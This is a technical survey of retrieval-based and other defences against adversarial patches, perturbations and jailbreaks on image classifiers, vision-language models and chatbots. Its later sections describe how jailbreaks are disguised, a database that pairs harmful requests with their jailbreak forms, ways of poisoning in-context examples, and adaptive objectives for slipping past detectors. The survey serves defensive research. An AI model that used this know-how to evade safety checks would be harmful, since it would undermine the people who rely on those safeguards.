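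The results are not comparable either, because VRAG gives one yes-or-no answer for a picture, while SATED has to outline every patch and repair the picture. An accuracy on ImageNet photographs, half of them clean, cannot be converted into an mAP for pedestrians. Some of the disagreement may also come from the choice of model. SATED uses a Qwen2.5-VL model fine-tuned for locating objects, and the ordinary 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL was the only VLM in Kazoom and colleagues' tests that recognised the largest patches well without examples.

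Both claims could also be true, because examples might help with familiar attacks but not with new ones. Most of VRAG's tests used patches made with Brown and colleagues' method, which also supplied patches for the database. The tests on the classifier ViT-B-16 may be an exception, because Kazoom and colleagues name Patch-Fool as their attack on this kind of network and do not list it among the database's sources. With four examples, Gemini 2.0 scored between 93.5% and 99.0% on those tests, about as well as on the others. This is some evidence that examples can help with an unfamiliar method, but the CLIP embeddings of Patch-Fool patches may be close to those of stored patches.

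One experiment could largely settle whether retrieval is needed. A researcher would give the same VLM the same clean and attacked images with four prompts: a bare question, a written description, retrieved examples, and the description with the examples. For each attack tested, the database would exclude all patches made by the same method. If the description alone worked as well as the description with examples, the retrieval system would add computation without improving detection.

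### Detecting small perturbations with fixed phrases

SATED and VRAG both look for a visible region, so neither suits perturbations spread thinly over a whole picture. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector for these, called A4D. Perturbations that people cannot see still shift CLIP's embeddings, and many attacks shift them in a similar direction. Because CLIP places texts and images in the same space, a defender can look for this shift by comparing an image with phrases such as "An image with corrupted pixels".

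A4D uses ten such phrases and 200 clean images. It first computes the cosine similarity between each clean image and each phrase. For each phrase j, this gives a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j. If a new image has similarity u_j to phrase j, its score is

$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{10} v_j\,\frac{u_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Clean images score 0 on average, and a high score suggests an attack. The weights v_j come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of similarities that varies most among the clean images. With only two phrases, for example, the clean images' similarities to each phrase might have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A new image with similarities of 0.23 and 0.22 would then lie 3 and 2 standard deviations above the means. If the two similarities tend to rise and fall together, both weights are 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and the score is (3 + 2)/√2 ≈ 3.5.

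This calculation does not guarantee that attacks move images in the direction in which clean images vary most. Krakover and colleagues chose the method because it separated clean from attacked images slightly better than simpler methods such as averaging.

They tested seven attacks on four classifiers and reported the ROC-AUC, where 0.5 means random guessing and 1 is perfect. PGD repeats small gradient steps, AutoAttack combines several attacks, and Square only queries the classifier. These three could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. DeepFool, like Carlini and Wagner's attack, has no fixed limit and searches for a very small change.

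| Classifier | PGD | AutoAttack | Square | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Mean of all seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.936 | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.925 |
| ResNet34 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.956 | 0.863 | 0.856 | 0.933 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 0.773 | 0.786 | 0.925 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.982 | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.850 |

A4D separates most attacks from clean images very well, but is much weaker against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues found that the perturbations from these two attacks follow the edges in the picture, while the others look more like random noise, which CLIP is sensitive to. Perturbation size may matter too, since both attacks try to keep it small. Testing all seven attacks at the same perturbation size would separate the two explanations.

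On ConvNeXt-Tiny, an older detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the classifier's internal features are, beat A4D on average when it was tuned for each attack. The published averages cover different attacks, because the older detector was not tested against AutoAttack there. On the six attacks used to test both, A4D averages 0.828, and the older detector averages 0.834 even without being tuned for each attack. But the older detector needs access to the classifier, while A4D needs only the image.

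A4D stores no attacks, but Krakover and colleagues used attacked images to design it. They picked the phrases by hand based on how well each worked on a validation set. The choice mattered because similar phrases can perform very differently. "A noisy image", for example, hardly separated clean from attacked images. They also used validation images that included attacks to compare ways of combining the similarities. The chosen method's validation scores are identical to its main test scores for DeiT-Small in every column, so the same images may have been used for both validation and testing. If so, those test scores are probably somewhat inflated.

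The detector takes about 0.009 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 2.25 seconds for VRAG with Gemini 2.0, so a defender could easily run it on every input. But Krakover and colleagues did not test it on adversarial patches or against an attacker who optimises the perturbation to fool CLIP as well as the classifier.

### Comparing an image with altered copies of itself

An adversarial perturbation often depends on exact pixel values, so blurring or compressing the picture may weaken it. The same change should barely affect how a model interprets a clean picture. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) uses this difference to protect VLMs that describe pictures. It considers attacks that cause a plausible but false caption, such as one about a fire hydrant for a photograph of a dog with a frisbee.

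VALD makes K = 10 altered copies of the image x by cropping a little off it, hiding some pixels, blurring it or compressing it. The VLM's image encoder then computes an embedding z for the original and for each copy T_k(x). VALD accepts the image as clean if

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(z(x),\, z(T_k(x))\big) \ge \tau$$

Kadvil and colleagues choose the threshold τ using clean images only, so that about 95% of them pass.

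If an image fails, the VLM captions the original and all ten copies. A small language model turns the eleven captions into embeddings, and VALD checks whether their patterns of similarity diverge. If the captions agree well enough, VALD keeps the original caption. Otherwise, a larger language model (Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters) writes a new caption from the details most of the captions share.

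For the VLM LLaVA-1.5, VALD detected between 99.1% and 99.8% of attacked images, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 4.0% of clean images. For Qwen3-VL, it detected between 91.2% and 98.7% and wrongly flagged 7.0% of clean images. As with VRAG, a flag is less likely to be correct when attacks are rare. When 95% of the inputs to LLaVA were clean, only about 57% of flags were correct.

False alarms do less harm here than in a system that blocks images. A wrongly flagged image still gets a good caption, but it takes about 23 seconds instead of 2. When 95% of inputs were clean, the average was 3.8 seconds per image.

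The choice of alterations also affects how well VALD resists attacks. One of the attacks, M-Attack, applies random crops while optimising the perturbation, so the perturbation still works after cropping. Kadvil and colleagues score captions by their similarity to human ones. Under M-Attack, LLaVA scored 0.360 without a defence and 0.359 with a version of VALD that used only crops. With the full mixture of alterations, it scored 0.673, compared with 0.722 for clean images without a defence. An attacker who optimises against all the alterations at once might do better than M-Attack, but Kadvil and colleagues did not test this.

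VALD needs no attack examples but still depends on representative clean ones. When Kadvil and colleagues tested it on a second set of photographs without resetting the thresholds, it still caught nearly all attacks but flagged more clean images. VRAG's threshold could have the same problem.

### Masking patches with a proof

All the results so far come from tests against particular attacks. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead proves that, for certain images, no patch up to a chosen size can change the classifier's label. It works with any image classifier and doesn't need stored attacks or a VLM, but it outputs a label instead of flagging the image.

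The idea is to cover parts of the image until one mask hides the whole patch. Trying every possible position would take too long, so PatchCleanser uses a small number of larger masks. Let n be the width of the image, p the largest patch width the defender expects, and k the number of mask positions along each side. The distance s between neighbouring positions and the width m of each mask are

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p+s-1$$

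For an image 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch and k = 6, this gives s = 33 and m = 64. The defence has 36 masks, each covering about 8% of the image. At least one mask completely covers the patch, wherever it lies.

In the first round, PatchCleanser applies each mask separately and records the classifier's label. If all 36 labels agree, it outputs that label. If they disagree, a second round tests each label that differs from the majority. It keeps the mask that produced the label and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If all the resulting labels match the label being tested, PatchCleanser outputs that label. If no minority label passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

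Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a dog as a cat. Mask A hides the patch, and the classifier predicts "dog". Mask B hides part of the dog but not the patch, and the classifier predicts "fox". The other 34 masks give "cat". Adding any second mask to mask A leaves the patch hidden, so the prediction stays "dog". Adding mask A to mask B hides the patch and changes the prediction from "fox" to "dog". PatchCleanser therefore rejects "fox" and outputs "dog".

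The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image x correctly under every pair of masks:

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here F is the classifier, y the correct label and 𝓜 the set of masks. If this condition holds, PatchCleanser cannot output a wrong label in either round. The first-round masks cannot all give the wrong label, because one of them hides the patch and gives the correct one. If the wrong label is in the minority, it fails its second-round test, because one of the second masks hides the patch. If the wrong label is in the majority, the correct label is in the minority and passes its test, so PatchCleanser outputs the correct label instead of falling back on the majority label.

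Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images that meet this condition. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the assumed limits, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defence. Xiang and colleagues report these figures for ImageNet with a vision transformer as the classifier:

| Largest square patch | Share of the image | Certified accuracy |
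|---|---|---|
| 1% of pixels | 1% | 66.4% |
| 2% of pixels | 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% of pixels | 3% | 59.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | 8.2% | 46.1% |
| 112 × 112 pixels | 25% | 20.5% |

For patches covering up to 3% of the image, PatchCleanser's accuracy on clean images is about 84%, only one point below that of the undefended classifier. Its certified accuracy of 46.1% is not directly comparable to VRAG's 99.25% on patches of nearly the same size. Certified accuracy is the share of images that PatchCleanser will label correctly whatever the patch contains and wherever it is placed, while VRAG's figure is its detection accuracy on 400 test images, with patches that were not designed to evade it.

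Checking the certificate requires the clean image and its correct label, so a user cannot tell whether a new photograph is among the protected ones. The certificate does not cover patches larger than the defender assumed. Overestimating the patch size is safer than underestimating it, but it makes the masks bigger and gradually lowers certified accuracy. Two patches need more masking than one. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each and 63.2% for one patch of 2%.

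Kazoom and colleagues object that PatchCleanser assumes geometrically simple patches. This is only partly fair, because the certificate covers a patch of any shape that fits inside the assumed square, since an attacker may leave some of the square's pixels unchanged. But long, thin patches require other masks. When Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for squares to 49.8%.

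PatchCleanser takes about 0.67 seconds per image with 36 masks. A version with fewer masks takes 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy for a 2% patch is only 44.3%. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified patch defence for images with one label. PatchCleanser itself needs no training, although other work, such as *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), looks for ways to train classifiers to cope better with masks.

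Some newer defences do not need an estimate of the patch size, but they do not prove robustness. *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal et al., 2025) blurs the regions that most influence the classifier's answer. On an easier ten-class version of ImageNet, it correctly labelled 94.4% to 96.0% of successfully attacked images, against 90.3% to 92.2% for PatchCleanser. However, the comparison reduced PatchCleanser's masks from six to three. If these numbers are per side, a 32-pixel patch requires masks 96 pixels wide, each covering 18% of the image instead of 8%. The method was also not tested against an attacker who knows how it selects the regions to blur.

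A defender who only wants to flag attacks can get a guarantee for more images. Minority Reports, an older defence, also masks the image and raises an alarm when the predicted labels suggest a patch. Using the same masks as PatchCleanser, Xiang and colleagues certified Minority Reports for up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. This guarantee is weaker because an attacker can trigger the alarm on purpose and leave the system without a label. VRAG has the same weakness, since it gives no label for a flagged image, and it offers no guarantee.

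## Does the same method work on text?

Researchers have also used stored attacks to protect two kinds of language model, classifiers and chatbots. An attacker might change a few words in a film review so that a classifier labels it negative instead of positive, or write a prompt, called a jailbreak, that gets a chatbot to fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse. The defences look up stored attacks much as VRAG does, but only some of them flag the input as an attack.

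### Classifying text with retrieved examples

A language model can classify text from a few-shot prompt, which here consists of an instruction I, labelled examples (x₁, y₁) to (x_k, y_k) and the new text x. The classifier outputs the label to which the model assigns the highest probability:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; p\big(y \mid I, (x_1,y_1), \dots, (x_k,y_k), x\big)$$

Researchers call this in-context learning. In the plain version, the examples are a random sample from a training set. In the retrieval-based version, a retriever picks the training texts most similar to x.

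Yu, He and colleagues (2024) attacked both versions in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, mainly using the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2. In three of their six tasks, the model judges whether a review is positive or negative. In two it judges whether a text supports a statement, and in one it sorts questions by type. They tried three retrievers: BM25, which looks for shared words, and SBERT and Instructor, which compare embeddings.

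Their three attacks on the input look for the words that most influence the answer and replace them. TextBugger relies mainly on typos, TextFooler on near-synonyms, and BERT-Attack on words that another language model suggests for the context. In one case, changing "commercially used" to "commercially utilize" in a statement about magnetic trains flipped the answer from false to true. In a test with 100 texts, people still labelled 82% to 87% correctly after these attacks.

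The attack success rate is the share of the classifier's accuracy that the attack destroys:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

On RTE, one of the tasks about whether a text supports a statement, the BM25 version labels 71.48% of clean texts correctly and 26.35% after TextFooler, so the attack's success rate is 45.13/71.48, or about 63%. Retrieving ordinary examples instead of choosing them at random helps a little, lowering the average success rate across all six tasks and three attacks from 59.0% to between 54.1% and 54.9%.

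### Adding attacked texts to the examples

To improve on this, Yu and colleagues proposed DARD, which adds attacked texts to the pool of examples:

1. The defender runs the three attacks on training texts.
2. The altered texts that fool the model go into the pool with their original labels.
3. The retriever searches the enlarged pool for each new text, but may put only one version of any training text into the prompt.

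Without the limit in step 3, most of the retrieved examples were variants of the same text, which lowered both accuracy and robustness.

DARD corrects labels but does not alert the operator to an attack. An altered statement tends to retrieve similarly altered statements paired with the right answers, which can help the model answer correctly despite the odd wording.

Yu and colleagues tested DARD only on RTE, with eight examples per label. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the three attacks.

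| Retriever | Ordinary pool | Pool with attacked texts (DARD) | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.1% | 63.0% | 11.1 |
| SBERT | 88.2% | 58.5% | 29.7 |
| Instructor | 82.5% | 71.7% | 10.8 |

The paper's headline reduction of 15 points compares the best version with DARD, which uses SBERT, to the best version without it, which uses BM25. When both use the same retriever, the reduction ranges from 11 to 30 points. Fine-tuning the model on attacked texts gave 60.5%, about the same as the best version of DARD.

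Even so, the protected classifier remains weak. With SBERT and DARD, it labels on average 31% of attacked texts correctly, up from 9% without DARD. Guessing "true" or "false" at random would be right about half the time. Accuracy falls below chance because the attacks keep trying replacements until one works.

The test also provides little evidence about new attacks, because the pool contains attacks made with the same three methods as the test attacks. Yu and colleagues chose which training texts to attack by retrieving the neighbours of the test texts. A real defender would not have those test texts in advance. They report starting from 872 test texts and finding 7,293 distinct neighbours, but their summary of the datasets lists only 277 test texts and 2,489 training texts for RTE. The figure of 872 matches the number of test texts for one of the review tasks, so the size of the pool behind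 the RTE results is uncertain.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) extends the idea to models that classify table rows. It also improves robustness by changing only the examples in the context, not the model's weights.

### Matching prompts with known jailbreaks

For chatbots, the closest counterpart to VRAG's image search is a plain similarity check. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes one that flags a prompt if its embedding is close enough to that of a known attack prompt. The paper lists the ability to catch paraphrased attacks as an advantage.

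A jailbreak usually consists of a harmful request and a disguise, such as an invented role or a story. Whether the check works depends on which of these the embedding reflects. If it mostly reflects the request's topic, the search may miss a known disguise around a new request. The check may also flag a harmless request for a story in the same format if the embedding mostly reflects the disguise.

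Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, measured how well a retriever recognises which attack was used to disguise a harmful request. They mixed a few examples of one attack into a database of up to 50,000 other harmful prompts and checked whether the search returned examples of the right attack. For two attacks, 8 to 16 stored examples were enough to bring accuracy close to 100%. Accuracy was lower for an attack that translates the request into another language, partly because the database already contained prompts in several languages.

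Safety Context Retrieval (SCR) is a defence that uses stored examples to steer the chatbot but does not flag attacks. Each example pairs a harmful request with a safe answer. When a new attack appears, the defender applies it to a batch of harmful requests, generates a refusal for each and stores the pairs. SCR then puts the pairs most similar to the user's message ahead of it in the prompt.

The image experiments left open whether examples of one attack protect against another. In a test with a jailbreak called Skeleton Key, examples helped far more when they showed the same attack. Without a defence, the jailbreak succeeded 53.4% of the time across three small open models. A fixed set of examples lowered this average to 40.6%, although it raised the success rate on one model from 42.9% to 48.0%. A fixed set showing a different jailbreak lowered the average to 42.5%. With only four examples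 of Skeleton Key, the average fell below 10%.

### Working out the hidden request

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Defense*, propose a jailbreak detector called RAD. It retrieves known attacks and uses them not just for matching but to infer what the user is really asking for and which strategy disguises the request.

The database that accompanies the paper, *RAD Database and Paper-Core Evaluation Data*, has 10,991 records. Each contains a request, a jailbreak prompt, an analysis and guidance, and a model helped to write the last two. Because a record includes both the request and its disguised form, it can serve as a worked example of how to disguise a request. The records come from 892 harmful requests, so each request appears about 12 times on average, mostly in different disguises.

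A prompt might ask the chatbot to play a character in a novel who explains how to bake bread, or one who explains how to make a weapon. The search may return role-play jailbreaks in both cases, so a detector that flags every close match would block both prompts. The detector can let the bread recipe through if it infers the underlying request.

*RePD* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2024) uses retrieval for a similar purpose. The defence stores jailbreak templates, and a matching template helps the chatbot separate the hidden request from the text around it.

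A detector's operating point is its balance between missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10 jailbreaks and 10,000 harmless prompts a day. At one operating point, the detector stops 9 jailbreaks and rejects 100 harmless prompts (1%). At another, it stops 8 jailbreaks and rejects 10 harmless prompts (0.1%). The better choice depends on how much harm the extra jailbreak could do. Yang and colleagues evaluated RAD at a range of operating points and report that a defender can control the balance. Adding a new attack strategy requires new records but no training.

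Researchers tested RAD on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, using strong attacks such as PAP, which relies on persuasion, and PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. They report that RAD made both attacks much less effective while rejecting few harmless prompts.

The test requests do not overlap with the 892 requests behind the database. But the database includes records made with PAP and PAIR, 1,995 of them with PAIR, so results with the full database mainly show how RAD handles new requests disguised by methods it already has examples of. The harmless prompts are 313 synthetic counterparts of the harmful ones. Even if a detector rejected none of them, its true rejection rate for such prompts could be nearly 1%. All the data are in English.

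The examples in a prompt can also show good behaviour. *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* retrieves both preferred and dispreferred samples and reports better refusals of attacks on five models. The equivalent for VRAG would be to include clean images that resemble attacks in its prompts.

### Attacks on the examples themselves

All these defences assume that the examples are trustworthy. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can cause wrong labels by altering only the examples. The attack, advICL, adds, deletes or swaps letters, or replaces words, starting with the most influential words. Each altered example must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original.

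The table gives the attack success rate on LLaMA-7B, an early open language model.

| Task | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of an encyclopedia article (DBpedia) | 59.4% | 91.3% | 97.7% |
| Sentiment of a film review (SST-2) | 41.9% | 44.0% | 56.4% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 42.0% | 78.4% | 90.8% |
| Whether a text supports a statement (RTE) | 77.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

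The rate was also higher with eight examples than with one on the other two models, for all four tasks. However, the attacker could alter every example in the prompt, so more examples meant more text to tamper with. The experiment does not show what happens if only one of eight examples is malicious.

Yu and colleagues repeated the attack a year later on LLaMA-2. They allowed fewer changes, at most 15%, and found much lower success rates but the same trend. Calculated from their accuracy figures, the average success rate over six tasks rises from 17.7% with two random examples per label to 26.1% with sixteen, and it rises on every task. With examples retrieved by BM25, the rate rises on five of the six.

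Retrieval made this attack somewhat more effective. With eight examples per label, the average success rate was 24.1% for random examples and between 27.7% and 31.5% for retrieved ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model relies too heavily on examples that closely resemble the new text. An attack that swapped the examples' labels succeeded far more often, around 90% of the time, whether or not the examples were retrieved.

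An attacker who plants an example in a database usually cannot know which text will later appear beside it, so Wang and colleagues also optimised examples against several texts at once. With eight examples, this attack succeeded on 72.3% of unseen texts for DBpedia but only 9.7% for RTE, so the danger to a shared database depends strongly on the task. In VRAG, too, an attacker could target each example that improves accuracy.

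### How text differs from images

An attacker can't change a word by an invisible amount, the way they can shift every pixel of an image, so text attacks have to replace whole words. If every word in a 20-word sentence has ten possible substitutes, there are 1.14 million ways to change exactly three words. Attack programs avoid trying them all by starting with the words that matter most to the classifier.

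Text also has no natural equivalent of the pixel budget ε. The altered text should keep the original's meaning, but similarity between embeddings measures this only roughly. One altered example from Yu and colleagues changes Slovenia's population from "5.5 million" to "5.5 billion". Both statements are false, so the label is still right, but the meaning has changed.

A jailbreak's disguise can run through the whole prompt, leaving the defender no patch to cut out and compare. Indirect prompt injection is closer to the image case, because the attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) describes a defence against it that stores no attacks and instead favours material relevant to the user's question. The researchers report that it was the only defence tested that stayed usable against a fully adaptive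 attacker. This claim needs independent confirmation because only the defence's developers have tested it.

The databases also store different things. A printed patch keeps roughly the same colours and shapes wherever somebody sticks it, so a stored copy can match it directly. A jailbreak strategy can be used for any request and worded in almost any way. Attacks that reuse a template still repeat text that the retriever can match, which may explain why 8 to 16 examples were enough in Chen and colleagues' experiment. PAIR writes new wording for each request, so a retrieved example may share the strategy but few of the words, and the language model has to recognise the shared strategy.

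## When and why does retrieval-based detection fail?

Kazoom and colleagues show that VRAG can miss a patch that looks like the background around it. They did not test VRAG against an attack family deliberately kept out of the database, an attacker who knows about the detector, or tampering with the stored examples. Experiments on related systems suggest that each of these could defeat VRAG, but they do not show how easily.

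### Patches that blend into the background

VRAG has difficulty detecting a patch whose colours and texture resemble those of a noisy background. Kazoom and colleagues give an example but do not report how often this happens. Both stages of the detector probably contribute. A cell in which the patch merges with the background may not resemble the stored patches closely enough, and there is no longer a sharp border or out-of-place object for the VLM to detect.

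Kazoom and colleagues placed their patches at random, so a patch would match its background only by chance. An attacker can arrange the match on purpose. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, describe an attack that first searches for the best place to hide a patch. It gives each location (i, j) the score

$$G(i,j) = \sum_{\text{pixels in the patch}} \frac{J}{\text{Sens}}$$

J measures how much the classifier relies on a pixel to recognise the correct class. Sens measures how easily a person would notice a change there, and is higher in smooth areas than in textured ones. Each pixel adds J divided by Sens to the score. If J is 0.6 on both a smooth wall and a patch of gravel, and Sens is 10 on the wall and 2 on the gravel, each pixel adds 0.06 on the wall and 0.3 on the gravel, so the attack targets the gravel.

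Dutta and Zhang's attack starts with the original pixels and alters them gradually, with a penalty for visible changes. They report that the resulting patches got past several defences that look for conspicuous regions. The attack requires full knowledge of the classifier. It also computes a new patch for each digital image, so it does not produce a sticker that works anywhere, but a defender cannot store a copy of the patch in advance.

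Natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog, pose a different problem because they may stand out from the background without looking like an attack. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested eleven defences and concluded that these patches are hard to detect mainly because they come from a different data distribution, and not, as is commonly thought, because they lack the abrupt pixel changes that many defences look for. Training existing defences on a more varied collection of patches improved their average precision by about 15%. Adding natural-looking patches to VRAG's database might help in the same way, but would not solve the problem of a patch made to match one particular background.

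### Attacks missing from the database

VRAG's database contains patches from Brown and colleagues' method, the work on SAC, and BBNP, a method for making natural-looking patches without access to the target model's internals. Among the digital tests, only those with Patch-Fool used a method outside this list, and Kazoom and colleagues did not design them to test detection of unfamiliar attacks. They calibrated their thresholds on held-out images, but new images can still contain the kinds of patches already in the database. They do not state whether any patch appeared in both the database and the tests.

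A detector may rely on an accidental feature of the test attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017) found this problem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* when they examined a method that seemed to recognise attacked handwritten digits. The border pixels of clean MNIST images are almost always black, and the attacks had brightened them slightly. The method was detecting this brightening, and it found no difference between clean and attacked images on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. VRAG might similarly rely on the sharp edges of digitally pasted patches.

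Kazoom and colleagues argue that VRAG can handle unfamiliar shapes because its search compares embeddings, with no assumptions about geometry. They write that an irregular patch remains detectable as long as its similarity to a stored example is above the threshold τ. CLIP can embed a star as easily as a square, but a test needs to establish whether a new kind of patch will reach the 0.77 threshold. A patch can also have an unfamiliar texture.

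When the search finds no match, the VLM apparently decides from the instruction alone. An unmatched attack would then put it back in the zero-shot setting, where Gemini 2.0 scored between 53% and 63% on ImageNet-Patch. Since half of those images were clean,

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

At 60% accuracy, the detection rate is only 20 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, so a VLM with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 25% of the attacks.

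A hold-out test would measure how much VRAG depends on stored examples of the same attack:

1. Collect patches from several attack methods, with different patches for the database and the test.
2. Remove every patch made with one method from the database.
3. Choose the threshold and the prompt without using that method.
4. Test the detector on new patches made with the missing method and on clean images.
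5. Put the method's stored patches back and repeat the test at the same false-alarm rate.
6. Do this for each method in turn.

The generalisation gap is the difference between VRAG's detection rates for one method's patches when the database contains similar patches and when it does not. If those rates were 96% and 71%, the gap would be 25 points. The researcher should also record how often the search finds a match, to help distinguish a VLM that recognises attacks without relevant examples from a search that finds useful examples from another method.

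Zheng and colleagues' dataset would suit this test. It contains 94,000 images with 94 patches made by 13 methods, or about seven patches per method. The attacks target object detectors, but the test would still work because VRAG does not use the protected model. Each patch appears in 1,000 images, so if VRAG misses one patch, it may miss it in hundreds of images. A fair estimate of uncertainty should therefore treat the patches, not the images, as the independent samples.

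The results should also include the attack method against which the defense performs worst, because an average can hide a serious weakness. When Zheng and colleagues used the patch detector SAC to protect the object detector YOLOv3, the average precision for finding people was 72.9% across the attacks but 48.9% in the worst case. With NAPGuard, another patch detector, the figures were 88.5% and 82.6%.

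### Testing an attacker who knows the detector

The paper on VRAG reports no adaptive attack. It claims that the system can detect adaptive patches designed to evade "simpler defenses", but evading a simpler defence is not the same as evading VRAG. A proper test would optimise the patch against the classifier and the detector together:

$$\max_P \; \mathbb{E}_{I,t}\big[\ell(f(A(P,I,t)),y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_r s_r < \tau \;\text{ or }\; V=\text{“no”}$$

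Here A pastes the patch P into the image I at the position, size and rotation given by t, f is the classifier, and ℓ is its loss for the correct label y. The highest similarity of cell r to a stored example is s_r, and V is the VLM's answer.

What the attacker must do depends on which of two versions of the detector is used. If the detector accepts every image without a match, the attacker only has to keep all the cells below τ. If the VLM always makes the final decision, the attacker needs it to answer "no". Staying below τ would still help, because the VLM would then receive no examples of attacks.

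Optimisers handle penalties more easily than strict conditions, so the attacker could instead minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{I,t}\Big[-\ell + \lambda\sum_r \max(0,\,s_r-\tau) + \mu\,p_{\text{yes}}\Big]$$

where p_yes is the VLM's probability of answering "yes", and λ and μ set the importance of each penalty. If two cells score 0.83 and 0.79 and the rest are below 0.77, the search penalty is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08 before multiplying by λ. It disappears once both cells are below the threshold. The attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a wrong label and the full detector, run normally, does not flag the image.

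The test should cover attackers with different levels of knowledge. Carlini and Wagner distinguish an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but not its exact parameters or data. For VRAG, the third attacker might know the encoder and the published attack methods but not the stored patches, and could use those methods to build a substitute database. Carlini and Wagner also recommend reporting the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate to make detectors easier to compare.

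A detector can weaken an adaptive attack even when the attack avoids detection. *SpaNN* (2025), which presents a patch detector, describes an attack that tried to hide people from an object detector and included the patch detector's score in its loss. The patches that avoided detection were less effective at hiding people. The same could happen with VRAG if the colours or textures a patch needs to fool the classifier also make it resemble stored patches.

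Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could bypass many of the defences in their benchmark. Defences were harder to bypass if they had complex or random components, or if they relied on properties shared by all patches. VRAG has a complex component, the VLM, but its search relies on resemblance to particular stored patches. It is therefore not clear from the benchmark how well VRAG would resist adaptive attacks.

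### Attacks on the encoder and the VLM

Attackers can manipulate embeddings like the ones VRAG uses for search. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) shows how to alter an image or sound slightly so that its embedding moves close to that of an unrelated input chosen by the attacker. The attack worked on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which place several kinds of media in one embedding space, and a black-box version worked on Amazon's commercial Titan embedding.

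Evading VRAG's search could be easier in one respect, because the attacker only has to stay away from the stored attacks rather than reach a particular target. It is harder in another, because a patch can change only part of the image and the same pixels must also fool the classifier. An attack on the embedding alone therefore does not show that a patch can both evade the search and fool the classifier.

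Encoders can also be defended. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) used generative models to reconstruct the altered input several times and combined the results. On ImageBind, this reduced the success rate of adversarial illusions to nearly zero. VRAG could reconstruct each image before the search, but this might also smooth away the patch that the search is supposed to find.

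The VLM is vulnerable to patches as well. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) attacked VLMs that interpret road scenes. They optimised patches on three versions of CLIP to move the embedding of a road scene towards that of a stop sign picture. They then showed the altered scenes to other VLMs and asked which object was most likely to affect the car's next decision. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o judged that the answer described a stop sign that was not there.

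| VLM | Success without a defence | After SAC | After PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 33.3% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 37.2% | 32.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.5% | 10.3% | 7.6% |

The attack also affected two of the models that Kazoom and colleagues used, or close versions of them. It succeeded on Qwen2.5-VL-72B 15.4% of the time, and it caused Gemini 2.0 Flash to respond to the imaginary stop sign in 21.5% of scenes when asked what the car should do next. Two older patch attacks fooled GPT-4o less than 2% of the time in the first task, so a patch made for a different kind of model may not fool a VLM.

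These patches covered about 1% of the image. In the digital tests, they also changed each colour value of the original picture by at most 16/255, which made them hard to see. Each cell in VRAG's 5×5 grid is 4% of the image, so such a patch could fill at most about a quarter of one cell. Under the crude coverage model described earlier, even a stored copy of the patch would match a cell only if the patch filled at least about 37% of it. The faintness of the digital patches would also make retrieval difficult.

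Printed patches worked less often. In ten real scenes, they fooled Llama three times, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash twice each, and Claude once. Ten scenes are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but the successes show that the attack can still work after a patch is printed and photographed.

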